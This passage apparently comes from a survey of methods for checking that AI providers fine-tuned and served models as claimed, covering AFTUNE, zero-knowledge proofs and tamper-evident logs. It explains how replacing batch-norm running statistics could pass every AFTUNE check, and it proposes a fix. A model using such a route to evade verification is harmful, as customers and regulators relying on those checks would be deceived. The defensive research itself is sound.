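If 100 out of 1,000 blocks are wrong, checking ten at random gives a 65% chance of finding at least one of them. A small change is much harder to catch, since a single wrong block has only a 1% chance of being checked. AFTUNE made fine-tuning 11% to 28% slower for a language model with 14 billion parameters, and 26% to 71% slower for a much smaller image model.

Jin and colleagues tested only transformers. They hash weights, optimizer states (the numbers that guide each weight update), activations and gradients, but don't mention running statistics. This would leave a gap in a batch-normalized network. In training mode, the layers normalize with batch statistics, so a false running mean changes none of the hashed values. The company could therefore replace the running statistics and still pass every check of the fine-tuning. A simple fix, in principle, is to hash the running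 statistics at each block's edges and recompute their updates along with everything else.

AFTUNE can also check individual answers from a finished model. A permanent change to one block would affect every answer, so a customer with a trusted hash of the statistics would soon find it through repeated checks. Checking a random 10% of the blocks for each of 22 answers would give about a 90% chance of finding the change. However, 16-bit rounding errors were large enough to hide deliberate changes to the model's internal signals, so Jin and colleagues recommend at least 32-bit precision for these checks.

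Other proposals replace protected hardware with mathematical proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a zero-knowledge proof that a model came from a public starting point, a declared training program and a committed dataset. The proof can be checked without revealing the private data behind it. Each training step took 17 to 31 seconds to prove, even though the method trained only small matrices added to the model. A run of 1,000 steps would need roughly five to nine hours of proving, but checking the final proof took less than 0.2 seconds.

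*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that checks random parts of a calculation instead of every step, which makes proofs several orders of magnitude faster to produce. The method assumes that the model was trained correctly, so it can't detect tampering with the normalization statistics that happened before the model's owner committed to them.

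*FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to let anyone with an ordinary processor check an answer from a commercial language model without seeing its weights. The operator first commits to the model's weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing words. The proof then shows that the operator has a record of a calculation that matches those commitments and produced the answer, within set limits for rounding and other deviations.

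A model that adapts in use needs more than a single commitment. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) suggests combining hashes of the model, the serving code and the runtime settings with a timestamp, and recording every change to the runtime rules in a log that reveals tampering. The paper would allow the model hash to be of either the checkpoint or the weights, but for a batch-normalized classifier, only the checkpoint's hash would cover the statistics. The log would also need a new entry whenever the statistics changed.

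Customers of the large AI companies can't yet rely on such checks. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon sell protected computing but don't offer it to customers who request answers through their main services for running AI models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any equivalent. The paper rates the technology as near-term and estimates that companies could adapt their existing systems within two to three years if a regulator required it.
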